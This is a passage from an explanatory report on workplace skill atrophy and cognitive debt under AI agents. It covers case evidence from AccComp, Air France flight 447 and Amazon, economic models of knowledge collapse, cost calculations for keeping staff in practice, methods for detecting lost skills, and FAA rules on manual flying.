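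The studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban have no baseline from before people used the tool. Bonabi and colleagues compare the ban with the eight weeks before it, when developers already had ChatGPT, so they measure the tool's value to its users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer-support workers does include such a baseline, and those workers did better during outages than they had before they got their AI tool.

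News reports about outages usually provide neither comparison. In November 2025 a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT, and Oh and colleagues cite coverage of how strongly workers had come to rely on language models. Such coverage shows that people use these tools heavily. If people respond to an outage by switching to another supplier's model or waiting an hour, the outage reveals nothing about how they work without AI.

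If there is a deadline, being slow can amount to being unable to do the work. AccComp's accountants needed about two years and outside consultants to recover, but they had the time. The copilots of flight 447 took the plane outside its safe limits in less than a minute. A payroll clerk who can still work out everyone's wages by hand, but needs three days to do it, cannot pay staff on time if the agent fails the afternoon before payday.

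### How few cases pass the test

| Case | What staff could not do | Could they once do it? | Other causes of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccComp, 2015 | Track differences between accounting and tax depreciation | Some could; others had never learned | Loss of the firm's expert, more manual work, changed rules |
| Flight 447, 2009 | Fly by hand at high altitude, recognise a stall | Mostly never learned; possibly some atrophy on stalls | Iced probes, confusing displays, unclear command, surprise |
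| AWS, December 2025 | Not established | Not established | Misconfigured permissions |
| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | Recognise outdated advice, in one incident | Not established | Outdated wiki, weak limits on the effect of errors |
| Diary study, 2026 | By their own account, some could not code or find bugs alone | One had never coded without AI; otherwise not established | Slower searching, tasks postponed on purpose |
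| Italy's ban, 2023 | No inability shown, only lower output | Does not apply | Loss of a useful tool, time spent getting round the ban |

AccComp is the only case here in which specific people appear to have lost a skill and the loss helps to explain the damage. Even there, the evidence that they once had the skill is what the accountants and their colleagues remembered. Flight 447 meets these criteria only in part, because the pilots' lack of skill clearly mattered, but only their response to the stall might be explained by forgetting. None of the cases involving AI meets both criteria.

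Failures that occur when people have to change a system seem especially likely to persist. They are better evidence of cognitive debt because the people involved, like Storey's students and the programmers who took over Naur's compiler, may be capable enough but never have understood the system.

The low count does not show that skill atrophy is rare. A case counts only if somebody knows what the staff could do beforehand, and that information is missing for both Amazon episodes. Some losses of skill also would not have led to a failure yet, since AccComp's accountants went seven years without one.

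### Why a firm might not publish what it finds

A firm that discovers its staff can no longer do their work has good reasons to keep this to itself. AccComp lost one client's trust over its errors, and other clients might also have had doubts if they had heard about the problem. An opponent could also use a written finding in court. An accident investigation made public Air France's internal review of its pilots' weaknesses, and the company later stood trial over a failure to train them. A lawyer might well advise a firm not to write such a review, or at least not to circulate it.

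A firm's business also affects which explanation it prefers. Amazon insisted that its own engineers had made a mistake. GeekWire points out that stories about outages caused by AI are especially unwelcome to Amazon because it sells agentic tools to its cloud customers. Amazon published two corrections of the Financial Times within three weeks, as *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, from the newsletter Last Week in AWS, notes. An accounting firm sells its employees' knowledge, so it might prefer to blame the software. Either explanation could be true, but firms are likely to be more forthcoming about some causes than others.

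Amazon says it reviews incidents, whether or not they affect customers, through an internal process called Correction of Error. These reviews could contain good evidence about what engineers knew and when, but a company has little to gain from sharing that evidence with its competitors.

Aviation differs because independent investigators examine crashes and publish their findings, and because flight recorders preserve what the pilots did. Even so, the BEA complained that crews often described lesser incidents so imprecisely that the importance of those incidents became clear only after it was too late to obtain cockpit recordings or fresh testimony. AccComp's case became public only because researchers found it by chance, and they withheld the firm's real name.

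## Why do firms let competence decline, and when is that reasonable?

A firm that keeps quiet about lost skills may never have decided to lose them. When an agent takes over a job, the savings appear in that quarter's accounts. If staff then forget how to do the job, this may cause no problems for years, as at AccComp, and the accounts don't show the loss during that time.

### Savings that managers can count

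Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company's AI assistant for programmers had cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours and had saved the equivalent of 4,500 years of developers' work in total, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. Nobody can put a figure on what the developers would have learned about those applications by upgrading them, though it may have been very little, since upgrades are tedious work. A manager therefore has to weigh a large reported saving against a guess about lost learning.

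Writing is a harder case. Amazon used to begin big meetings with everyone silently reading a six-page document, usually written by the project's leader. *Writing Crystalized Thinking At Amazon. Is AI Muddying It?* (Coulter, 2026) reports that Amazon now promotes an AI tool to its staff as able to produce such documents "in seconds". One long-serving employee told Coulter that they had often changed their mind while writing one. Amazon can estimate the hours its staff save, but not how many bad plans they would have dropped while writing. This loss is plausible but unmeasured, since Coulter spoke to just over fifteen employees, and some found the tool too poor to use.

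The manager who decides to cut practice may also leave before the consequences appear. Suppose a unit has a 6% chance each year of a crisis in which its staff must work without their agent, and its manager moves on after three years. The chance that no crisis happens during her tenure is 83% (0.94³ ≈ 0.83). If she stops paying for practice, she will probably be remembered for lowering costs, and a successor will have to deal with any later crisis. She could do this in good faith, because three years without a crisis would give her reason to think that practice was a waste.

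Staff can also leave and take their skills to a rival. If an insurer spends €40,000 training a claims handler who is then worth €15,000 a year more than her salary, the insurer recovers its money only if she stays for two years and eight months. A competitor that trained nobody can offer her part of that €15,000 as a raise. Every insurer may therefore want trained handlers but prefer that another firm train them. The problem is smaller with cognitive debt, because a programmer who understands one insurer's billing module cannot sell that understanding elsewhere. This gives a firm a better reason to pay for staff to study its own systems than to pay for general training, though it still loses the knowledge if they leave.

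Some firms train beginners anyway. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, has called replacing junior employees with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard", according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. A company as large as Amazon can move people between many teams, so it may keep more of the benefit of training them than a small accounting firm would.

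### Targets for using AI

Firms can also reward delegation directly. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and in 2026 it began tracking employees' token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which relays a Financial Times report. Tokens are the small pieces of text that suppliers count to measure AI use. Some employees had agents do unnecessary tasks to climb the rankings. Officially the numbers did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them.

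Amazon closed one leaderboard, KiroRank, in May. According to the e-commerce site Shopifreaks, in *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026), a spokesperson said employees had built it informally and it was never meant to promote AI use for its own sake. Meta closed a similar ranking that covered 85,000 employees, the Miami Herald reports.

Employees can meet a weekly-use target by asking one question a week, which threatens nobody's skills. Ranking them by tokens used is more harmful, because an agent uses far more tokens to do a whole job than to answer a question about a concept. Such a ranking would probably have put the programmers who learned most in Anthropic's trial below those who let the assistant write their code.

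Employees may feel pressure to delegate even without a leaderboard. In June 2025 Jassy told staff that people who embraced AI would be well placed at Amazon, and that the company expected to need fewer corporate employees, according to Fortune (2025). Together, those statements give employees a reason to be seen using AI.

Amazon has since changed its advice. It circulated new guidelines to software engineers in September 2026 and published them on 27 October, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that they put results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, token counts and adoption rates become "deeply flawed" when managers detach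 them from results, and an engineer whose work does not benefit from current tools has made "a finding, not a failing". The same article gives a commercial reason to reconsider encouraging AI use. Uber had spent its entire 2026 budget for one coding agent by April, and its chief operating officer said the extra use had not yet led to useful features for customers.

Amazon still monitors how much its teams use AI. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *亚马逊：在 AI 时代考核一名工程师，应看业务价值而非 AI 使用量*, managers are to ask why the 10% of teams that use AI least are not getting more out of it, and whether heavy use really speeds up the 10% that use it most. Amazon says its heaviest users deliver more and that teams without AI are falling behind. That may be true, though able teams might use more AI and yet deliver more for other reasons.

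The new guidelines remove the reason to run pointless tasks, but they do less to protect competence. Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Marc Brooker, a senior Amazon engineer, told CNBC that one measure the company looks at is "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live systems. Storey's students would have scored well on that measure for their first six weeks. Amazon also says it prefers to judge people by long-term outcomes. Those should include the problems caused by code that nobody can safely change, provided that someone is still measuring when the problems appear.

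A separate rule commits Amazon's retail engineers to "forego performance and cost improvements to maintain human understanding and traceability", according to Mint's *Amazon tells its engineers to avoid the 'bleeding edge'*. Few firms openly make this trade-off. The rule's effect will depend on whether teams that slow down to follow it get into trouble for launching less.

### A model of cognitive debt

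People might end up with too little skill even if nobody sets them a foolish target. Economic models can show how this would follow from certain assumptions, but they contain no measurements of skill in real firms.

In *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary paper by Shuchen Meng of New York University, a person's unaided ability (*k*) and cognitive debt (*b*) depend on the share of work they hand to AI (*a*) and how much they practise (*x*):

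*k*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*) × *k*ₜ + ℓ(1 − *a*ₜ) + *ν* × *x*ₜ

*b*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *r*) × *b*ₜ + d(*a*ₜ) − *ρ* × *x*ₜ

Ability fades at the rate *δ*. People rebuild it by practising and by doing work without AI, represented by the term ℓ(1 − *a*). Debt grows by itself at the rate *r*, like a loan with interest. People add to it when they hand work to AI, represented by the term d(*a*), and reduce it by practising. *ν* and *ρ* measure how well practice rebuilds ability and reduces debt, respectively.

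In the model, people hand over work until the extra output they would gain today is worth no more to them than the future cost in lost learning and added debt. Taking on some debt is therefore rational. Someone who cares little about the future, such as a manager who expects to leave, takes on more. So does someone who thinks the AI is unlikely to fail, and people judge that from recent experience:

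*p*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *λ*) × *p*ₜ + *λ* × *c*ₜ

Here *p* is the perceived chance of a crisis, *λ* is how quickly people revise it, and *c* is 1 if a crisis has just happened and 0 if not. If *λ* is 0.1, someone who starts with an estimate of 30% lowers it to about 10% after ten periods without a crisis. People then hand over more work, and their debt rises relative to their ability. Meng assumes that this makes a crisis more likely, so in the model the real danger grows while people feel safer. Meng takes the pattern from the economist Hyman Minsky, who thought that calm years in finance encourage risky borrowing.

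A crisis does not necessarily correct the decline in competence. If people are less able than before but still have to meet an output target, their best short-term option may be to use even more AI. For example, a claims team with a backlog after an outage might give all of it to the agent.

The central result depends on debt growing faster than skill fades. In Meng's simulation, debt grows by 10% a period and ability fades by 4%. But debt is defined as a gap between tasks and ability, and it is hard to see why such a gap should grow by itself. Under the equations, if someone stopped using AI and did everything by hand, with no extra practice, their debt would keep growing by 10% a period even while their ability improved. The proof that debt outgrows ability also leaves out deliberate practice, although people in the model can choose to do it.

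Meng's assumption that people feel safer after each quiet period also matters. Meng concedes that it would not necessarily hold for people who understood how their own reliance raises the risk. But it is easier to accept, because AccComp's accountants did come to feel safe with a program that kept working.

### Models of shared knowledge and training

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model knowledge that many people share. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how shares differ from government bonds and how much risk she can bear. People who work out a decision themselves tend to learn both at once, and some of the general knowledge reaches others. For example, a claims handler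 who studies a garage's invoice to settle a claim also learns how garages pad their bills, and she tells her colleagues. If an agent settles the claim for her, she has less reason to study the invoice. Her colleagues then don't hear about the padding, and eventually the agent lacks that knowledge too, because it draws on what people have learned.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how this can tip over. Suppose a profession's shared knowledge, *G*, loses a fifth of its value each year as conditions change, and its members' effort, *e*, adds to it:

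*G*ₜ₊₁ = 0.8 × *G*ₜ + *e*ₜ

If the members put in 20 units of effort a year, knowledge settles at 100, where they add as much as they lose. Studying a case is worthwhile only if there is enough shared knowledge to make sense of it, so suppose the members stop studying when *G* falls below 50. An agent that gives good advice for no effort makes studying less attractive, so suppose the threshold rises to 90. Knowledge can still stay at 100, but a bad year that reduced it to 85 would now start a decline to zero, whereas before the agent the profession would have recovered. If the agent improves until the threshold is 120, everyone stops studying immediately and knowledge falls to zero even without a bad year.

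Acemoglu and colleagues find, in a theoretical model, that more accurate advice from agents makes a collapse of general knowledge possible from more starting points, and that beyond a certain accuracy the collapse happens from any of them. People may therefore be best off with agents that are less accurate than they could be. Better ways of pooling what people learn make collapse possible from fewer starting points and always help. MIT's Stone Center draws a policy from this result, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A theoretical working paper that had not been peer reviewed when it came out is weak support for such a drastic policy.

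Whether knowledge falls to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort, a condition that summaries of the paper often omit, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out. In the invented example, people study fully or not at all. If they always kept up a quarter of their effort, knowledge would settle at 25 instead of zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model are identical and never overlap. In a real firm, senior staff work beside juniors for years and can pass on what they know, as long as the firm still hires juniors.

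As evidence that people already share less, Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study which found that Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, became less active as people turned to AI tools. An employer has more control over the problem than a profession does. It pays for the claims handler's effort and also gains when she tells her colleagues about the garage, so it can reward her for both, if it notices.

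In a model by Ide (2025), which Acemoglu and colleagues summarise, firms can automate entry-level tasks, but doing so can reduce long-run growth because novices pick up tacit knowledge by working with experts. This result depends on the assumption that novices have no equally good way to learn. If an AI tutor could teach them what a senior colleague would have shown them, firms would lose less by automating entry-level tasks.

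### The case for letting skills go

Unaided skill is often not worth keeping, although these models assume it is. Good office clerks could once add long columns of figures by hand quickly and accurately. That skill faded when spreadsheets took over, and no sensible firm pays its accountants to practise it in case the spreadsheets fail. Staff now spend that time on work that customers value more. Keeping up every skill that machines have made redundant would take much of the working week.

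Practice can also harm customers. If an agent decides claims better than people do, a handler who practises on real claims gives some customers worse decisions. She could practise on old claims instead, but then she produces nothing that day.

Staff who are kept in practice may also be a poor fallback. Suppose a firm's agent normally settles 10,000 claims a month. Ten handlers who each settle ten claims a day would get through 2,200 in a month of 22 working days. Even with their skills intact, they would leave 78% of the claims undone, and they might make more mistakes than the agent on the rest. A second AI system from another supplier might take over the whole load within an hour, and the firm would not lose that capacity through lack of practice or resignations. Such a firm could protect its customers better by spending the money on a second system than on keeping people in practice.

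The argument is strong, and spreadsheets show when it holds. They almost never add up wrongly, so nobody needs to be good at addition to check them. If one computer breaks, another is readily available. Accountants still have to choose which figures to add, but that doesn't require being quick at addition. If spreadsheets disappeared, people could get reasonably good at addition again within weeks.

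A claims agent may pass some of these tests and fail others. It can make mistakes that only someone who knows claims would notice. It refers disputed fires to a person, and judging them takes skill that handlers developed on ordinary claims. A firm that lost that skill could not rebuild it in weeks. The insurer could safely let its handlers forget how to lay out a settlement letter, but it has much weaker grounds for letting them forget how to tell a genuine claim from a false one. A second AI system helps with outages, but not with claims that both systems would get wrong.

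### How likely does a crisis have to be?

When a skill is neither clearly obsolete nor clearly essential, a firm can compare the cost of practice with the loss that practice would prevent. Suppose a firm has ten specialists who each cost €100,000 a year, and each spends 5% of their time, about two hours a week, working without the agent. The practice costs:

10 × €100,000 × 5% = €50,000 a year

Suppose also that in a crisis, specialists who had kept in practice would prevent a loss of €1 million. Practice then pays when:

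yearly chance of a crisis × loss prevented > yearly cost of practice

The break-even chance is €50,000 ÷ €1,000,000, or 5% a year, which is one crisis every 20 years on average. If two hours a week were too little and the specialists could prevent only half the loss, the break-even chance would double to 10%.

Practice may also be useful on ordinary days. In the earlier example of an agent that handled 10,000 claims a month, a team that caught 80% of its mistakes let through 100 fewer mistakes a month than a team that caught 30%. If each mistake costs €20 to fix, that saves €24,000 a year. If practice accounts for the whole difference, only the other €26,000 has to come from preventing losses in a crisis, and the break-even chance falls to 2.6%.

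A backup system, by contrast, reduces the value of practice. At a 6% yearly chance of a crisis, practice is worth €60,000 a year, or €10,000 more than it costs. Suppose the firm could instead keep a second AI system ready for €20,000 a year, and that this would prevent the loss in nine crises out of ten. The second system would be worth €54,000 a year, or €34,000 more than it costs. Practice would then help only in the one crisis in ten that the second system didn't cover, so it would be worth €6,000 a year, far less than its €50,000 cost. On these figures, the firm should buy the second system and let the skill decline.

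A real firm would have to guess most of these numbers, and the chance of a crisis would be the hardest. The unit's manager has had three quiet years, so she would probably underestimate it.

### When every customer loses the same agent

A second system is worth that much only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Two products that run on the same supplier's model, or in the same data centres, may fail together. If the second system prevented the loss in only half of crises, it would be worth €30,000 a year. That is €10,000 more than it costs, the same net gain as practice.

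Outside help has a similar weakness. AccComp could hire its old vendor's consultants because it was the only firm in trouble. Suppose the firm with ten specialists could also hire contractors, who would charge €200,000 and reduce its loss from €1 million to €200,000. A crisis would then cost the firm €400,000 in total. Specialists who had kept in practice would save it that amount, so practice would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a crisis were above 12.5%. But when a large supplier's agent goes down, all its customers need the same contractors at once, and most can't get them. The specialists would then save the full €1 million, and the break-even chance would fall back to 5%.

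The kind of crisis therefore matters as well as how often it happens. In each row below, the firm has an 8% chance of a crisis each year, and practice costs €50,000.

| Chance of a crisis at this firm alone | Chance of a crisis at all the supplier's customers | Yearly value of practice | Does practice pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | €32,000 | No |
| 4% | 4% | €56,000 | Yes |
| 0% | 8% | €80,000 | Yes |

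Government action, like a technical fault, can cut off many customers at once. In 2026 the US government acted to block foreign nationals from a leading American AI model, which caused panic among European politicians, according to Fortune (2026). A European firm whose second system also came from an American supplier would have had reason to worry about both systems.

*Cognitive Debt* models this danger by assuming that crises become more likely as fewer suppliers share the market. It measures concentration by summing the squares of the suppliers' market shares, which gives 0.25 for four equal suppliers and 1 for a monopoly. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, because a large supplier may run a more reliable service than a small one. Customers would then face fewer outages, though each would stop more firms at once.

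Practice at one firm also helps other firms. If its specialists can carry on by themselves during an outage, it leaves the few available contractors free to work for others. Nobody pays the firm for this benefit, so even firms that correctly weigh their own costs and benefits may keep less skill than would be best for their industry as a whole. Competition partly offsets this, because an insurer that can still pay claims during an outage may win customers from those that can't.

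## How can an organisation detect the loss and keep the skills it needs?

AccComp's managers found out what their accountants could not do only after removing the software. A firm that wants to find out earlier first has to decide which skills it needs to keep, because testing and practising everything an agent does would take up much of the time the agent saves.

### Choosing what to keep

A payroll team of six at a company with 2,000 employees might use an agent to collect timesheets, calculate pay, send payments to the bank and answer queries. The team can list these tasks and work out when somebody would have to do each one without the agent.

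| Task | When the team would have to do it unaided | What somebody must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Get money to staff | On payday | Send last month's payments again and correct them later |
| Calculate overtime and sick pay | Within a week of payday | Apply the pay rules by hand |
| Notice wrong payments | Every month, while the agent is running | Tell a correct payslip from a wrong one |
| Restart the agent after a failure | Before the next payday | Find out which payments have gone out, so that the agent doesn't pay anyone twice |
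| Change a pay rule | By the date a new law takes effect | Know where and how the system applies the rule |
| Lay out payslips | Never | Nothing |

For the first task, a simple fallback replaces most of the skill. Almost anyone on the team could send the payments, though some employees would have the wrong pay for a few days.

Handling overtime and sick pay takes skill, and the team can estimate how much it needs. Suppose 300 employees have one or the other each month, and a practised clerk needs five minutes for each case. That is 25 hours of work, which two clerks can finish in under two days. If they are out of practice and need 15 minutes per case, the work takes 75 hours, or a full week for the same two clerks. The team might therefore decide that three of its six members must stay able to do a case in five minutes, so that two are available when one is on holiday, and that the other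 three can let the skill go.

The answer also depends on how long the agent might be unavailable. Repeating last month's payments works for one payday. If the supplier suspended the agent for three months, the company would keep paying people who had left, and mistakes would accumulate faster than two clerks could correct them.

### Finding out what people can still do

The most direct check is a timed test without the agent. The payroll team could give each of its three clerks 20 old cases with known answers and record their errors and time. The errors deserve more attention, because Arthur and colleagues found that people lose more accuracy than speed when they stop practising. Ideally, the team would run the first test before it starts using the agent, to get a baseline.

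Scores on small tests vary by chance. A clerk who gets 90% of test cases right in the long run will get 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a fall from 18 to 16 does not prove she has got worse. Repeating the test each quarter makes a real decline easier to see. But even a perfect score does not show that she would notice one wrong payment among 2,000 in her normal work, because in a test she knows she has to work out every case.

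To test how well people check an agent's output, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in it, which they call canaries. If a reviewer misses one, the firm can give them a break, a different task or retraining. In payroll, a manager might add a night-shift bonus to the pay of someone who works only days, and make sure that the bonus is never paid out. The method shows how people check on an ordinary day, but it cannot distinguish a reviewer who has forgotten the rules from one who is tired. It also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The results can overstate how well reviewers normally check, because people who keep finding mistakes may look harder for them. If the agent makes two mistakes a month and the manager plants 20 more, reviewers have 11 times as many to find.

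Mitchell and colleagues also suggest using records of people's approvals. A reviewer may be losing attention if she spends less time on each item but approves just as many, or if she stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. The same figures could mean that the agent has improved or that she has learned to read its output faster. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking approvals is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that any such measure can become a target. A reviewer who knows that her manager times her can leave the page open without reading it.

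A drill with the agent switched off tests the team as well as its members, including whether anyone remembers who knows the sick-pay rules and whether the old spreadsheet still opens. Staff should not know in advance exactly what will go wrong. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of how the government oversees pilot training, summarises a NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events, both in the predictable form common in airline training and in less predictable forms. The study found that the responses pilots had practised might not carry over to real flights.

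A drill that lasts an afternoon will not reveal the mistakes that would build up over three paydays without the agent. People can also put off hard tasks until the drill ends, as the South Korean chatbot users did while they were without their tools. A drill therefore needs a task that is due before it ends. Using a real payday would put wages at risk, but the team could rerun last month's payroll from a copy of the data.

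None of these tests would reliably detect cognitive debt, because a clerk who calculates pay perfectly may not know how the agent applies a new rule. A manager can check for that by asking someone to explain a recent change. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* cites a Business Insider interview in which David Martin of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) says it is easy to spot colleagues who have read only an AI summary, because they cannot answer follow-up questions. A good follow-up is to ask for a prediction that the team can check, such as what the system would pay someone who went part-time mid-month. This tests knowledge of only that rule, though, and someone who answers correctly may still be too slow to fix a fault on payday.

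The team can also count how many people can repair each system. The truck factor is a poor guide to this when an agent wrote the code. It is better to break something in a copy of the system and see who can fix it. The count will overstate the team's ability to repair the system if the only two people who succeed are on holiday at the same time, or if the real fault is a kind they have never seen.

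Storey lists some warning signs that need no test. Team members hesitate to change things for fear of unintended consequences, rely more on knowledge that only one or two people hold, or feel that the system is becoming a black box. These signs depend on people sensing their own ignorance, and the programmers who took over Naur's compiler did not sense theirs.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

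| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided practice | Indirect, from research on unused skills | Working time |
| Rotation between aided and unaided work | A laboratory experiment on attention | Handovers and relearning |
| Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's | An experiment on single decisions | Slower work that users dislike |
| One person understands each change | Proposed, with no test reported | A limit on how much the agent can produce |
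| Recording reasons | Proposed; old cases suggest that records alone are not enough | A few minutes for each decision |
| Simulator training | Required for US airline pilots; its effect on their everyday flying is unclear | Equipment and working time |

People who stop practising lose skill, so regular practice very probably helps, but the research does not show how much a firm needs. Martin recommends a week without AI every quarter, though the article gives no evidence for choosing a week. Four weeks a year is about 8% of working time, more than the 5% in the earlier break-even example.

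What people practise also matters. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, a BCG article (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026), describes an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month, with case studies, design exercises and briefings. This may sharpen people's general reasoning, but it doesn't give a payroll clerk practice in calculating sick pay. She would do better to work out 20 of the month's real cases before she sees the agent's figures. At five minutes a case, that takes an hour and 40 minutes, or about 1% of her month. She learns at once where she and the agent disagree, and her results can also serve as the timed test.

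Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), which reports a flight-simulation experiment. Participants monitored an automated engine task while doing two other tasks by hand, and at first they missed most of the automation's failures. Some of them then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a skill, so the benefit probably came from renewed attention. Moving people between different jobs requires more training, because they have to learn each one. Lockheed needed more labour hours when its workers kept changing jobs, so a payroll team might rotate its clerks only between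 payroll with the agent and payroll without it.

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept a system's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 participants who made nutrition decisions with an AI system's help. In one version participants had to decide before they saw the system's suggestion, in another they had to wait for it, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. Participants in these versions relied on wrong suggestions less than those who received a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced this reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

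The experiment supports cognitive forcing as a way to reduce automation bias. It was too short to show whether people who form their own view first keep their skills longer. The method is also harder to use with an agent that takes 40 steps. A developer can sketch her own plan before she reads the agent's, but she cannot form a view of every step in advance.

Shell uses a similar idea to train beginners. According to Goel and colleagues, its junior staff must frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. This helps people acquire a skill more than it prevents atrophy. The article reports that junior staff ask better questions and progress faster towards independent work, but it gives no figures and does not compare them with juniors who trained in another way.

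To address cognitive debt, Storey proposes that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before the team releases it, and that the team meet regularly to rebuild its shared understanding. She does not report a test of either idea. The first would limit how much an agent can contribute. For example, a developer who can study 200 lines of code an hour for four hours a day can approve only 800 lines a day, however fast the agent writes. In a post that Willison quotes, Mario Zechner, who created a framework for building agents, advises developers to have agents generate no more code each day than the developers can review, and to write by hand whatever determines the system's overall structure. Willison agrees that developers need to slow down but is not convinced that writing by hand is the best way to do it.

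One person is also a weak safeguard, as Storey's student team discovered, so a firm that adopts the rule would be safer with two. It would need to check their understanding, for instance by asking them for predictions.

Storey also wants teams to record both what they changed and why. Recording the reason takes a minute while somebody still remembers it, though records did not replace expertise for Naur's compiler or Fogbank. Some developers try to make records they can learn from. Willison quotes one who has a language model write each plan twice, once in technical detail for the model and once as an entertaining essay to build his own intuition. The developer says this works great, but nobody has checked whether the essays help him change the code more safely.

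All these remedies take time from ordinary work, so people will probably drop them if managers reward only output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets and making sure that whoever approves an agent's work does not benefit from approving it. Goel and colleagues report that managers at CNIL, France's data protection authority, assess whether employees can challenge AI output as well as use it. Mitchell and colleagues also argue for breaks, rotation and planted errors because these do not depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, so they still work when that judgement has declined.

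### What US regulators did about manual flying

Airlines have had to maintain pilots' skill at flying by hand, a task that automation took over long before AI agents existed. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued non-binding advice that airlines let pilots fly by hand more often. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reports that an analysis of flights, incidents and accidents found an increase in manual handling errors, and it warns that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly.

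Later that year the FAA issued a binding rule on training. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilots* (2022), airline pilots must practise these manoeuvres in an advanced simulator:

- slow flight by hand
- flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings
- departures and arrivals by hand, using instruments
- recovery from an upset, in which the plane gets into a dangerous position
- recovery from a bounced landing

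Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply, according to the FAA's *Air Carrier Training*. That was almost ten years after flight 447 crashed.

The rule covers practice in simulators, whereas the 2013 advice also covered ordinary flights. The inspector general's auditors found that the FAA did not know whether pilots flew by hand more often after the advice. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to confirm it. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines, and only two analysed how much their own pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew in. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they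 could, to reduce the chance of making a mistake while being graded.

Pilots' own opinions could not replace data on their skills. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs on a five-point scale, where a 4 was needed to meet the FAA's standards.

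The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) gave more detailed advice. It said airlines should assess manual flying as well as teach it, and should encourage pilots to fly a whole departure or arrival by hand from time to time. The captain should decide when this is sensible, based on the weather, the traffic and the crew's condition. The FAA advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. This caution is reasonable, because a quota might lead a tired pilot to fly by hand in bad weather to make up the hours, but the lack of a quota leaves the regulator with little to check.

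There is little good evidence on how quickly unused skills fade. An FAA document on manual flying cites a simulator study by Casner and colleagues for the claim that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced", but the study could not measure whether skills had declined, or how quickly.

In 2020 the FAA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* that it planned to ask airlines how they had responded to the 2017 advice, but it does not appear to have published any results. In its later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA holds each pilot responsible for being fully able to fly the plane by hand and asks airlines to identify suitable occasions for practice. Like the 2017 advice, this guidance has no legal force.

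Recent reports suggest that some old obstacles remain. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation training press, describes a survey of just over 20 airlines worldwide by IDT, a training consultancy. About 30% of respondents admitted knowing little about their pilots' proficiency in manual flying. Some commented that many airlines discourage or forbid practice on ordinary flights, and that pilots avoid it because they fear the airline's data monitoring will flag small deviations. The sample is small, and IDT has a commercial interest in training. But the fear is plausible, and a firm could discourage practice in the same way by counting practice mistakes in performance reviews.

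US regulators have therefore clearly changed what airlines must teach, but it is less clear that they have changed what pilots do in service. Pilots now practise some of the situations that the crew of flight 447 failed to handle, which is a gain. It is unknown whether they fly better by hand than they did in 2013, and fatal accidents are too rare and have too many causes to show it. IDT's president, Sunjoo Advani, also argues that simulators build basic skills but are forgiving, and cannot easily reproduce the surprise and fatigue of real flights. Realistic practice is easier to arrange in an office. A payroll team, for example, can practise on a copy of last month's data, which costs almost nothing and looks just like the real work.

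### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

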